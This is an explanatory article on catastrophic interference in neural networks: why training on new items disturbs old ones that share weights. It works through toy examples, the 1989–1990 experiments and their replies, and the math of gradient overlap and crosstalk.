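# Catastrophic interference: why changing one stored item disturbs others that share its weights

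## Stored items and the weights they share

Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt loss of what an artificial neural network has already learned when it learns something new. Psychologists working with small networks described it in 1989. Engineers now encounter related problems when they edit a single fact in a language model or try to remove a body of knowledge from it. Interference happens because a network's answers to many different questions depend on the same large set of adjustable numbers, so a change that corrects one answer can alter others.

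### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, and sends it along its connections to other units. Each connection has a weight, also a number, which multiplies the activation. A positive weight makes the receiving unit more active and a negative weight makes it less active. Activations change with every new input, but weights change only when someone trains the network, so whatever it retains from one occasion to the next is in the weights. Writers on language models usually call weights parameters.

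Take a network with three input units, which stand for whiskers, four legs and hooves, and one output unit, whose activation answers the question whether people keep the animal indoors. An input unit has activation 1 if the animal has the feature and 0 if it lacks it. A cat is then (1, 1, 0), with the right answer 1, and a horse is (0, 1, 1), with the right answer 0. The output is a weighted sum:

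$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$

Training needs a measure of error, and a common one is half the squared gap between the right answer $t$ and the output, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-y)^2$. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, how steeply the error would rise if that weight grew a little, and then moves the weight a step the other way. For this network the rule comes to

$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t-y)\,x_i$

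where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A weight moves only if its input unit is active, and it moves further when the error is larger. With all weights at 0 and $\eta = 0.5$, training on the two animals in turn goes like this:

| Training step | Whiskers weight | Four-legs weight | Hooves weight | Answer for cat (should be 1) | Answer for horse (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
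| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Horse | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.625 | 0.375 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Horse | 0.625 | 0.313 | −0.313 | 0.94 | 0 |

The training step on the horse corrects the horse's answer but makes the cat's answer wrong, because it lowers the four-legs weight, which the cat's answer also depends on. Alternating between the two animals gradually repairs the damage. The weights approach 2/3, 1/3 and −1/3, which give both answers exactly. The three weights could therefore store both animals, and the damage occurred because training on one animal alone does nothing to preserve the answer for the other.

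Larger networks have extra layers of units between input and output, and the backpropagation algorithm carries the same calculation back through these layers. It adjusts every weight that affects the answer to reduce the current error. If the current examples include nothing about cats, nothing in the calculation protects what the network had already learned about them.

### What counts as a stored item

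The finished network has three numbers, none of them about cats in particular, and no list with the entries "cat, yes" and "horse, no". McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) built a model of human memory on this principle in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, with a learning rule of the same form as the one above. In their model, the trace of an experience is a set of changes to the weights, not a copy of the experience. The network can use this trace to rebuild the original pattern of activation when given a fragment as a cue. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) concluded in *Distributed Representations* that a pattern that is not currently active does not exist anywhere in the network.

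For practical purposes, a stored item is an association that the network reproduces when prompted, such as a sum and its answer, or a person and her place of birth. This definition is behavioural, so it leaves open what inside the network corresponds to the item, and whether anything corresponds to it alone.

The boundary of this definition is unclear. Once the toy network's weights have settled, it outputs 0.67 for a seal (whiskers, no hooves, and flippers instead of legs), though it was never trained on seals. Hinton and colleagues saw no sharp line between memory and plausible reconstruction. In their account, the network supports a genuine memory because training changed the weights for that pattern, and a confabulation because training changed them for other patterns, though the person remembering may be unable to tell the two apart.

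McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing Models of Memory* describes a network that stores descriptions of the members of two gangs, with one unit for each member. If the connection between a man named Lance and the occupation of burglar is deleted, the network still retrieves "burglar" for Lance, because the members who most resemble him are burglars. The answer happens to be true in this case, but the network can produce it without the deleted connection, so getting the same answer as before is weak evidence that any particular connection is intact.

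### The lookup table and the network

A lookup table would store the two animals in separate rows, so changing the row for the horse would not affect the row for the cat. But the table would have no output for a rabbit until someone added a row for it, whereas the network immediately outputs 1 because a rabbit has whiskers and four legs.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, the program estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. It can keep these estimates in a table or compute them from weights. In notes on Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), chizkidd (2026) calls learning in a table quite trivial, since an update for one situation leaves the estimates for all others unchanged. An update to the weights changes many other estimates as well. Kang explains in lecture slides on the same subject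 that there are typically far fewer weights than situations, so each weight has to contribute to many estimates.

Hinton and colleagues considered this carry-over mostly a virtue. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it a little more likely that gorillas like them too. If a network represents the two apes by similar patterns of activity, it generalizes in the same way automatically, because the weight changes for chimpanzees also alter its output for gorillas. If it has one unit for each animal, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections leaves the gorilla unit's unchanged, and the designer has to add another process to get the same effect. Later evidence can undo the inference. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the link between onions and whatever part of the pattern all apes share, so that liking onions becomes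 specific to chimpanzees.

When the task is only to remember unrelated items accurately, the same carry-over is harmful and is called interference. A designer can prevent it by giving the items orthogonal patterns, whose inner product is zero. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that this also removes the generalisation.

The contrast with tables doesn't always hold, because items can share table entries too. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, arranged lookup tables in layers, limited how many inputs each table reads, and found that the arrangement generalised significantly above chance on several image-recognition tasks. A single big table would not. The layered tables probably generalise because an entry in a small table serves every image that produces the same few values at its inputs, so many images share the entry, much as the cat and the horse share a weight. Using tables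 therefore doesn't guarantee that each place in the store belongs to one item, which is the property that matters.

### Superposed storage

The philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to describe in general terms how such a store differs from a filing cabinet. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), identifies the essence of distribution as superposition, "multiple contents represented over the same space". A later paper of his, quoted in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, distinguishes two ways a network can do this. Different items can be patterns of activity over the same units, or one set of weights can encode many associations. Interference mainly concerns the second case, conveniently called "superposed storage", in which the network keeps many items in the same set of weights and reserves none of those weights for any single item.

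Van Gelder accepted that superposition comes in degrees. The toy network has only a modest amount of it, since the cat and the horse share one weight and have one each of their own. McClelland and Rumelhart's module is a purer case. It has eight units, each connected to the other seven, which makes 56 weights. They presented a single pattern of eight values, each plus or minus one, and repeated it until the module had seen it ten times, adjusting the weights after each presentation. The activations it produced grew in size from 0.5 to 0.7, and the module could now fill in missing parts of the pattern and correct distorted ones. The weights all ended up equal in size, and their signs recorded which units agreed with each other in the pattern.

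McClelland and Rumelhart then trained the module on a second pattern, as dissimilar to the first as possible. The new weight changes combined with the old ones, so a weight doubled where both patterns required the same sign and returned to zero where they required opposite signs. Although the two patterns now shared all 56 weights, the response to the first pattern was still 0.7, unchanged by training on the second.

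When patterns were similar, the result depended on the training. In another simulation, McClelland and Rumelhart trained a module of 24 units on three visual patterns, for a dog, a cat and a bagel, each with its own name pattern. The dog and cat patterns were similar (a correlation of 0.5), and the bagel resembled neither. The module received fifty distorted versions of each, in rounds of one dog, one cat and one bagel. It had more trouble with the dog and cat early in training, but by the end it completed every name and picture correctly, and the dog did not visibly contaminate the cat. A fragment of a picture that could belong to either animal still produced a blend. The rounds mattered because they brought every item back before the weights could drift far from it, and the 1989 experiments dropped that arrangement.

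Superposition is arguably too broad a definition of distributed representation. According to LibreTexts, older symbolic models of the mind also superpose their contents. In a semantic network, which is a web of labelled concepts and links, a single node for "has wings" can help to represent the robin, the canary and every other bird. Models that represent concepts as lists of features reuse the features in the same way. Distributed representation was supposed to be the alternative to these models. Van Gelder came to have doubts too, conceding in an encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, that it may be misguided to define distribution by how items map onto resources, and that its essence might be some other property.

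The objection matters little for the study of interference, which needs only a description of where items are stored, not a feature that distinguishes two schools of cognitive science. The semantic network is still worth remembering, because its entries share parts and yet can be read one by one.

### Three things that superposed storage is not

An item can be spread over many weights without sharing any of them with another item. If two separate networks of a thousand weights each are trained on one fact apiece, each fact is spread over a thousand weights, but the two facts have none in common. Items can also share a weight without being spread out. A network that multiplies its input by a single weight of 2 outputs 2 for an input of 1 and 6 for an input of 3, and both outputs depend on that one weight. Spreading an item over many weights protects it against damage, because losing one of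 them has little effect, but sharing weights exposes it to changes made for another item. Retraining one of the two large networks cannot affect the fact in the other, while raising the single weight to 3 changes every output except the one for zero.

"Weight sharing" also has an established meaning in convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Such a network uses one small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect an edge in the top left corner with the same weights it uses at the bottom right. Interference instead involves weights that affect the responses to two or more stored items, and these occur in networks of every design.

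The related idea with the most similar name is feature superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions of activity. Elhage and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023) explains it with coloured shapes. A network can give each colour and each shape its own neuron and represent a green square by activating the green and square neurons together, which Olah calls composition. It can also assign each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over a few neurons. Four on/off neurons have sixteen patterns, enough for sixteen coloured shapes if only one has to be represented at a time. If any combination of features can occur together, four neurons can represent only four features. The two strategies therefore compete, but a network can mix them when most features are absent most of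 the time.

All of that concerns activations, the network's momentary state, whereas superposed storage concerns the weights, which persist. In the toy network, each input unit stands for exactly one feature, so the input has no feature superposition, but the cat and the horse still share a weight.

### Three claims about shared storage

A network that keeps learning must change enough to store new items but stay constant enough to keep the old ones. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity problem. Superposed storage makes it acute because learning new items requires changing the same weights that store the old ones.

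People often conflate three claims. The first is that stored items share weights, which is a claim about what the network's responses depend on. The second is that changing one item disturbs others, and the eight-unit module shows that this does not follow from sharing alone. The third and strongest is that the items have no separate existence in the network, so that nothing in it is one item rather than another. Mutual disturbance does not establish this either. Removing the "has wings" node from a semantic network removes that property from every bird, though each bird still has its own entry.

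## The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Researchers who built distributed networks in the 1980s knew that new training could disturb old learning, but they sometimes wrote as if the disturbance were mild or easy to avoid. Most of their simulations were unlikely to reveal it, because the network practised all its items together throughout. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained networks on one set of items and then on another. The networks lost the first set so much faster and more completely than people do that McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference.

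### How people forget a list

New learning makes people forget too, which psychologists call retroactive interference. McCloskey and Cohen took their human baseline from an experiment by Barnes and Underwood (1959), in which subjects learned eight pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal". Once the subjects could give every adjective on seeing its syllable, they learned a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives, such as "dax" with "keen", until they had more than 90% of it right. Psychologists write this design as A–B, A–C, where A is the shared cue and B and C are the two responses.

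When Barnes and Underwood asked subjects to recall the adjectives from the first list again, they could still give about half of them. Results from control groups suggested that the passage of time did not account for the loss. The loss grew gradually as subjects practiced the second list.

That is ordinary interference. Catastrophic interference is more sudden and closer to total, but no fixed threshold separates the two.

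A person who can't produce "regal" may have lost the association, or may still have it but be blocked from recalling it by "keen". Delprato, in a thesis on this kind of forgetting, calls these possibilities unlearning and competition, and explains that recall tests without time pressure keep the effects of competition small. A network that gives a wrong answer may likewise retain some of what it had learned about the right one.

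### Adding ones, then adding twos

McCloskey and Cohen's first task was simple addition, presented roughly as they thought children meet it, with the easier sums first. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and described it in detail. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units (those between the input and the output) and 24 output units. Each unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, for a total of 2,600 connections.

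Twelve input units coded each of the two numbers in a sum, and the remaining four coded the operation. Each digit activated three neighbouring units out of its twelve. The digit 0 activated the first three, 1 activated the second to the fourth, and so on up to 9, which activated the last three. The output used the same code, with twelve units for the tens and twelve for the ones. Digits that differ by one therefore shared two active units, so many different sums had nearly the same input. For example, 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 shared six of their seven active input units, though they have different answers.

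The network first learned the 17 "ones" sums, which are all the sums of 1 and a digit from 1 to 9, in either order. McCloskey and Cohen trained it until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. They then trained it on the 17 corresponding "twos" sums, and after each pass tested it on the ones sums without further practice on them. They counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the pattern for the right answer than to the pattern for any other possible answer. This "best match" rule is lenient, since a badly degraded output still passes if no other number fits it better.

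The network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, which is only 17 presentations, and to 30% after the second. It was down to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten, and 0% by the fifteenth.

The sums 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belonged to both sets, so the network kept practising them throughout the second stage. Its performance on them still got much worse during the first passes through the twos, so lack of practice can't fully explain the interference. The weight changes for the other fifteen sums must at first have outweighed the corrections for these two.

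McCloskey and Cohen also trained the network concurrently, drawing problems at random from the whole set throughout. This way it learned to add any two digits from 1 to 9, and it could learn their products as well. It therefore had more than enough capacity to hold the ones and the twos together, and it lost the ones because of the order of training.

### The two lists in a network

McCloskey and Cohen next gave a network the task that Barnes and Underwood had given to people. As McLaren (1993) explains in *APECS*, the input is a syllable and a "context" that signals which list is in use, and the output is an adjective. Without the context, the same input would require "regal" on one occasion and "keen" on another, and no set of weights could produce both. After training the network on the first list and then the second, the experimenter presents "dax" with the context for the first list.

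After training on the second list, the network answered "keen" and showed no sign of having learned "regal" from the first. People still remembered half of the first list after an amount of practice on the second that left the network with almost none of it. Even minimal practice on the second list made the network lose nearly all of the first. Giving each syllable, context and adjective its own unit, rather than a pattern spread over many, made no difference. But when McCloskey and Cohen alternated the two lists during training, the network reached 100% on both.

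They then tried several remedies. They changed the number of hidden units, in case the network needed more room, and changed the learning rate. They trained the first list well past mastery and froze some of the weights during later training. They also replaced the target activations of 0.1 and 0.9 with 0 and 1. None of these changes reduced the interference to an acceptable level.

Network size generally seems to have mattered little. Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same results in the arithmetic task with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. These networks were all tiny, so we can't infer much from them about networks a thousand or a million times larger.

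McLaren repeated the list experiment with only two pairs and a slightly modified form of backpropagation, and examined the weights. The network could learn "keen" only by suppressing "regal", its existing response to "dax", and the old response could not then be recovered. A safer solution would produce "regal" only when the syllable and the first list's context occur together. Training on the first list alone does little to favor this solution, because every item in the list has the same context. If the lists alternate, the difference in context matters from the start.

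### Ratcliff's recognition experiments

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied recognition, a different kind of remembering. People study a series of items and then say whether a test item was among them, without having to produce anything from memory. Ratcliff modelled this with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at the output after passing it through a smaller number of hidden units. The experimenter can treat a close match between input and output as a sign of recognition.

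The forgetting was again rapid. A single learning trial on a new item could cause a significant loss in well-learned old ones. The output for an old item was often a blend of that item and the new one. In the larger networks, items learned in groups were retained better than items learned one at a time, but they still suffered a large loss. Adding hidden units did not help here either.

People generally get better at telling studied items from new ones with more learning. Ratcliff also found that in his networks this ability either declined with learning or rose and fell irregularly, a problem that a simple recall test would have missed. He added output units meant to respond differently to old and new items, but they became active for everything. Adding a context signal did not solve the problem, and neither did starting with a network that had already learned other material.

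The poor discrimination probably comes from transfer, an improvement in the response to one item caused by training on others. A network trained to copy many patterns may become good at copying patterns in general, including ones it has never seen. It then reproduces a new item almost as accurately as an old one, so the match between input and output no longer indicates which items it was trained on. A network could therefore stop forgetting its old items and still fail as a model of recognition, because recognition requires telling old items from new ones.

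### Hetherington and Seidenberg's reply

Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted that the interference was real but doubted that it was as general as McCloskey and Cohen suggested. They first repeated the addition experiment. They dropped 2 + 1 from the ones and 1 + 2 from the twos, which left two sets of 16 sums with none in common, and trained the network for 40 passes on each. Averaged over five runs, the number of ones the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 (54%) after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 (18%) after five, close to McCloskey and Cohen's figures. The interference was slightly less severe later in training. In a follow-up with the same schedule, the network still got 12.5% of the ones right after 40 passes through the twos, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network got none right by the fifteenth.

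Hetherington and Seidenberg then asked whether the network had really lost the ones. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus had measured how much less practice he needed to relearn a forgotten list than to learn it for the first time. He called the difference savings. If learning the twos had erased everything specific to the ones, the network should need as long to relearn the ones as to learn an equally difficult set it had never seen. They therefore trained the network that had learned the ones and then the twos on the ones together with a new set, the threes.

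After three passes, accuracy on the ones had risen from 12.5% to 86.3%, and after five it was 97.5%. But the network did about as well on the threes, which were new to it, over those first five passes. So most of the early speed must have come from something that helped both sets, probably what the network had already learned about addition, rather than from savings specific to the ones. Across the first 25 passes, the network did make significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, so something specific to the ones had survived.

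In a control experiment, a fresh network learned the ones and the threes equally easily, which rules out the explanation that the ones are simply easier to learn. But the network in the main experiment had just learned the twos, and that practice might help with the ones more than with the threes even in a network that had never seen either. Excluding this possibility would require training a new network on the twos first and then on the ones and threes. Hetherington and Seidenberg did not report such a test, so their evidence for savings is good but not conclusive.

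Their second illustration was a model that learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words. Twenty training trials on PINT made its pronunciation of TINT worse, because the two words share a spelling pattern but not a vowel sound. Two more trials on TINT then reduced the error to below what it had been before the PINT training. Damage that two trials can repair is a much smaller practical problem than the recall scores suggest, provided that the old items appear again in training.

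Hetherington and Seidenberg pointed out that schoolchildren's practice sheets usually mix new sums with earlier ones, rather than covering all the ones and then all the twos. They imitated this with a five-stage schedule that phased in new sets of sums and phased out old ones. Each set had 13 sums, and no sum was in more than one set. The table shows how many times each set appeared in a single pass.

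| Stage | Ones | Twos | Threes | Fours | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each new set caused a small drop in performance on the ones sums, but the network soon recovered, and the drop was noticeably smaller by the fourth stage. Training no longer included the ones after pass 40. At pass 75, after 2,730 trials on other sums, the network still got 11.8 of the 13 ones right on average, or 91%.

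The last 35 passes included no refresher trials, so refreshers can't have been repairing the damage during them. Under strict blocks, a single pass through the twos had removed nearly half of the ones. The gradual schedule must therefore have led the network to weights that later training disturbed much less. Perhaps the mixture of sets had taught it more of what all additions have in common, so learning a new sum required smaller changes. Hetherington and Seidenberg did not test this explanation.

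### How far the reply holds

The reply is convincing for school arithmetic, because a modest amount of mixing prevented the collapse and mixing is closer to what teachers do. Murre (1992) developed the approach further in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, calling it "random rehearsal training".

The reply is much weaker against the comparison with Barnes and Underwood. Their subjects learned one list and then the other, with no refresher trials in between, and still kept about half of the first. Because people learned in the same strict sequence, one can't dismiss the network's near-total loss as the product of an unrealistic schedule. Hetherington and Seidenberg made a similar concession about Ratcliff's results. Recognition experiments also present items in strict sequence, and their quick presentations and simple, unrelated items leave little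 opportunity for rehearsal. Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted that backpropagation in multilayer networks did not seem able to account for this sort of memory, but they suggested that most learning is different.

The savings measure has lasted better than any single result obtained with it. In a later workshop report, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, all the researchers used savings to measure forgetting. Later experiments showed that forgetting can be deeper than it was in the addition network, since some networks did not relearn their lost items quickly. A low recall score doesn't show whether a network can relearn quickly, so savings has to be measured afresh in each case.

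### What might have caused the loss

McCloskey and Cohen concluded that some interference will occur whenever new learning alters the weights involved in old learning, and that more new learning causes more disruption. McClelland and Rumelhart's eight-unit module showed that the first claim does not always hold. Something besides shared weights must explain why the losses in the 1989 experiments were so large.

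One possible cause of the interference is the similarity of the items. The addition problems had very similar inputs and the two lists used identical syllables, but the required answers differed in both cases. Neither experiment varied this similarity systematically. Similar inputs can't be the only cause, since Ratcliff found troublesome interference even with orthogonal inputs. In a network with hidden units, inputs that have nothing in common can still activate many of the same hidden units, so their outputs depend on the same weights leading out of those units.

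Murre reviewed six attempts to solve the problem and concluded that they all worked by reducing or getting round this overlap in the hidden layer. That is useful evidence about the cause, though a remedy can work by interrupting just one of several steps that lead to interference. McLaren placed more emphasis on how the network learns. Alternating the lists produces weights that work for both, so the same architecture can store both lists, but backpropagation fails to find those weights when the lists are trained one after the other. The two explanations are compatible, since overlap may expose the items to damage that sequential training then leaves unrepaired.

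## Why changing a shared weight disturbs other items

McCloskey and Cohen's addition network could store both the ones and the twos addition facts, but it lost the ones when it learned the twos. A memory with only two weights behaves the same way and is small enough to work through by hand.

### A memory with two weights

The memory has two input units and one output unit, so its output is $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Item 1 has input (1, 0) and target 1, and item 2 has input (0.6, 0.8) and target −1. We use the same error-correcting rule as for the cat and the horse. Both inputs have length 1, so a learning rate of 1 removes an item's whole error in one step.

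Suppose training on item 1 has produced the weights (1, 0). They are right for item 1, but they give 0.6 for item 2, which is 1.6 too high. The correction adds −1.6 times item 2's input to the weights:

$(1,\ 0) - 1.6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.04,\ -1.28)$

Item 2's output is now exactly −1, but item 1's output has fallen from 1 to 0.04.

The correction that item 2 needed and the inner product of the two inputs determine the size of this loss. The correction was −1.6. The inner product is the sum of the products of the inputs' matching components, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Multiplying them gives −0.96, which is how far item 1's output moved.

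The memory had room for both items, since the weights (1, −2) give the correct outputs, 1 for item 1 and −1 for item 2. Item 1 is right whenever the first weight is 1, regardless of the second, so its solutions form a line on a graph with one axis per weight. Item 2's solutions form another line, which crosses the first at (1, −2). Training on item 2 alone moves the weights straight to the nearest point on item 2's line, a distance of 1.6. The crossing, where both items are right, is at a distance of 2. Item 2's error is zero everywhere on its line, so it doesn't favor the crossing over any other point there.

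Alternating between the items eventually leads to weights that fit both. A step on item 1 changes the weights to (1, −1.28), which give −0.42 for item 2. Each round leaves 36% (0.6 squared) of item 2's previous error, so after four rounds the error is below 0.03. Learning is much slower when the inputs are more similar. With an inner product of 0.99, each round would remove only about 2% of the error, and the second weight would have to reach about −14 before the memory could give opposite answers to two nearly identical inputs.

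### The same rule in any network

The calculation carries over to larger networks. Write $f_i$ for the network's output for item $i$. The gradient of that output, $\nabla f_i$, is a list with one number for each weight, namely the rate at which the output rises as that weight grows. A training step of size $\eta$ on item $j$ moves the weights along item $j$'s gradient, in proportion to the slope of item $j$'s error, $E_j'$. (For half the squared error, the slope is the output minus the target.) The effect on item $i$ is then approximately

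$\Delta f_i \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla f_i, \nabla f_j \rangle\, E_j'$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients, which is the overlap of the items. In the two-weight memory, the gradient of an output is the input, so the overlap was 0.6 and the formula was exact. In a network with hidden units, the formula is an approximation because the gradients change as the weights change.

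The next table shows variations of the example. Item 1 always has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, and each row gives the result of one training step on item 2.

| Weights before | Item 2's input | Item 2's target | Overlap | Item 1's output before | Item 1's output after | Effect on item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.04 | Interference |
| (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Transfer |
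| (0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Transfer |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | None, since item 2 has no error |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | None, since there is no overlap |

Interference therefore requires both overlap and conflicting targets. Two items' targets conflict when the step that corrects one item moves the other's output away from its target. Even opposite targets do not always conflict. In the third row, training on item 2 helps item 1 despite their opposite targets, because the overlap is negative.

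Applying the formula to errors instead of outputs works badly for an item that the network has fully mastered. This estimates the change in item $i$'s error by multiplying the change in item $i$'s output by the slope of item $i$'s error. At the weights (1, 0), item 1's error and its slope were both zero, so the estimate was zero. But the output moved by 0.96 and the error rose from 0 to 0.46.

### Sharing is necessary but not sufficient

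The overlap between two items is a sum with one term per weight. Each term is the product of the two outputs' sensitivities to that weight, so it is nonzero only if both outputs depend on the weight. If the items share no weights, every term is zero, and training on one cannot change the other's output in this way.

New items must share weights with an old item to disturb it directly through the weights, but the old item can also change indirectly. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so an item can fade while the network learns others that use none of its weights. A chatbot's answer to one question also becomes part of its input for the next, so a change in the first answer can alter the second.

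Sharing weights is not sufficient for interference. Suppose a memory with two weights has to output 1 for the input (1, 1) and −1 for the input (1, −1). Both outputs depend equally strongly on both weights. If the weights start at 0, a learning rate of 0.5 corrects the output for either input in one step. Training on (1, 1) changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5), and training on (1, −1) then changes them to (0, 1). The second step lowers one weight by 0.5 and raises the other by 0.5. The output for (1, 1) is the sum of the weights, so it is still 1. The overlap of the two inputs (their dot product) is 1 − 1 = 0, so the items would not interfere whatever their targets were. The same cancellation, across 56 weights, preserved the first pattern in McClelland and Rumelhart's eight-unit module.

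*Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (Ibias, 2025) claims to prove the opposite. According to its central theorem, any method that learns by adjusting weights to reduce an error will suffer catastrophic forgetting when it trains on a new problem. The proof assumes that if two sets of weights solve different problems, they give different outputs for every input. The memory above is a counterexample to this assumption, since the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) both give 1 for the input (1, 1).

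Even if the proof worked, the theorem would establish less than it seems to, because Ibias counts any change in an old output, however small, as catastrophic forgetting. The weaker claim that new training nearly always shifts old outputs at least slightly is plausible, since two items will rarely have exactly zero overlap by chance. But that claim doesn't establish how large the shifts are, which mostly determines whether the interference is catastrophic.

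### How small shifts add up to a collapse

A single step with a learning rate of 1 is an extreme case. Networks usually train in many small steps that each change an old item only slightly, so the total disturbance depends on whether the changes add up or cancel. A hundred changes of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1, but if each went up or down at random, the total would typically be about 0.1.

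The addition task made the movements likely to add up. When scaled to length 1, inputs as similar as those for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 have an inner product of 0.86. Two random directions in a space of 28 dimensions, one for each input unit, would typically have an inner product of about 0.19. Every ones sum has a similarly close neighbor among the twos, with an answer one higher. The strongest effects of training on the twos should therefore all have moved the ones towards answers that were too large by one.

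Nothing corrected this drift, because most of the ones addition facts were no longer in the training set and their errors could not affect the weights. When old items are trained again, as in McCloskey and Cohen's concurrent training, the correction grows in proportion to the drift and limits it.

Hidden units make things worse in two ways. Consider a network with one hidden layer and a single output, which is a weighted sum of the hidden activations. Write $h_k$ for the activation of hidden unit $k$, $v_k$ for the weight from that unit to the output, and $s_k$ for how steeply the unit responds to its own input. The overlap of items $i$ and $j$ is then

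$\langle \nabla f_i, \nabla f_j \rangle = \sum_k h_k^i h_k^j + (x^i \cdot x^j)\sum_k v_k^2\, s_k^i s_k^j$

The left-hand sum comes from the hidden-to-output weights, and the remainder from the input-to-hidden weights. Orthogonal inputs make the remainder zero but do not change the left-hand sum. In many networks of the 1980s, hidden activations lay between 0 and 1, so that sum was always positive and every item overlapped with every other, as Ratcliff's results with orthogonal inputs suggested.

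Training on a new item also changes the weights into the hidden layer, so an old item now produces a different pattern there. The output weights were adjusted to the old pattern, so they can give a wrong answer for the new pattern even if they haven't changed. Items that barely overlapped at the start of training may also overlap more as their hidden patterns change.

Something similar may happen in language models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) compares ten models with publicly available weights, trained on one task after another. It describes attention becoming more diffuse in the early layers and representations partly collapsing in some deeper layers. These changes occur as the models forget, but that doesn't establish how much of the forgetting they cause.

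### Crosstalk and capacity

Overwriting depends on the order of training, but a linear memory can also give poor answers regardless of order, because its weights store many items at once.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in *Perspectives in Memory Research*, describe an early kind of memory that stores associations without correcting any errors. It multiplies each input by its target and adds all the results together to get the weights. The output for item $i$ is then

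$y_i = t_i + \sum_{j \neq i} t_j\,(x_j \cdot x_i)$

if every input has length 1. The sum on the right is crosstalk, the combined effect of all the other stored items on the answer. As Sejnowski and Rosenberg explain, crosstalk increases with the number of items, and orthogonal inputs minimize it.

For the two items from the start of this section, the rule gives the weights (0.4, −0.8) whichever item comes first. The outputs are 0.4 and −0.4, so both answers have the right sign but less than half the right size. Sequential error correction gave 0.04 and −1, so it almost completely lost the older item and got the newer one exactly right.

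How much crosstalk should we expect when the inputs are unrelated? Suppose a memory with $d$ weights stores $N$ items whose inputs are random directions of length 1 and whose targets are 1 or −1. The inner product of two such inputs averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each of the other items adds an amount of that size to the answer, with a random sign. Random amounts partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number:

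$\text{typical crosstalk} \approx \sqrt{N/d}$

With 1,000 weights and 10 items, the crosstalk is about 0.1, which hardly matters. With 100 items it is about 0.3, and the output has the wrong sign for roughly one item in 1,300. With 1,000 items it is about 1, as large as the answer, and the output has the wrong sign for roughly one item in six.

Interference can occur even when the weights could store every item. A linear memory with $d$ weights can store $d$ items exactly if no input is a weighted sum of the others, and error-correcting training on all of them together will find the right weights. The memory exceeds its capacity only when no set of weights can store all the items. In the two-weight memory, storing both original items requires the weights (1, −2), which give −2 for the input (0, 1). If a third item pairs that input with any other target, the memory cannot store all three,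 regardless of how long it trains or in what order.

The random case also suggests that sequential learning need not be catastrophic. Suppose a memory with 1,000 weights has learned one item with target 1 and then makes a single error-correcting step on each of 100 new random items. On average, the old output falls only to about 0.9, with a typical scatter of 0.3. It declines gradually because the overlaps are small and their signs vary. The collapse in the 1989 experiments required larger overlaps, or overlaps that repeatedly changed the old output in the same direction.

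### Evidence from deep networks and language models

In a network with hidden layers, the overlaps between all pairs of items form a table called the neural tangent kernel. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020), Doan, Bennani and colleagues used this table to derive a formula for forgetting across whole tasks. They assumed that the gradients stay constant during training, which makes the network behave like a linear memory whose inputs are the gradients.

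Under this assumption, the change in the old task's outputs depends on the angles between the directions in weight space that the two tasks use, and on the error remaining on the new task. The change can be larger when these directions align more closely, and it is zero if the network already fits the new task perfectly. For the two-weight memory without weight decay, the measure of this change is (0.6 × −1.6)², or about 0.92.

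Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the sum of the squared changes in the old task's outputs. Squaring removes the direction of a change, so an improvement on an old test item counts as much as a loss of the same size. They show that closely aligned tasks can affect each other strongly, but whether the tasks interfere or help each other depends on the targets.

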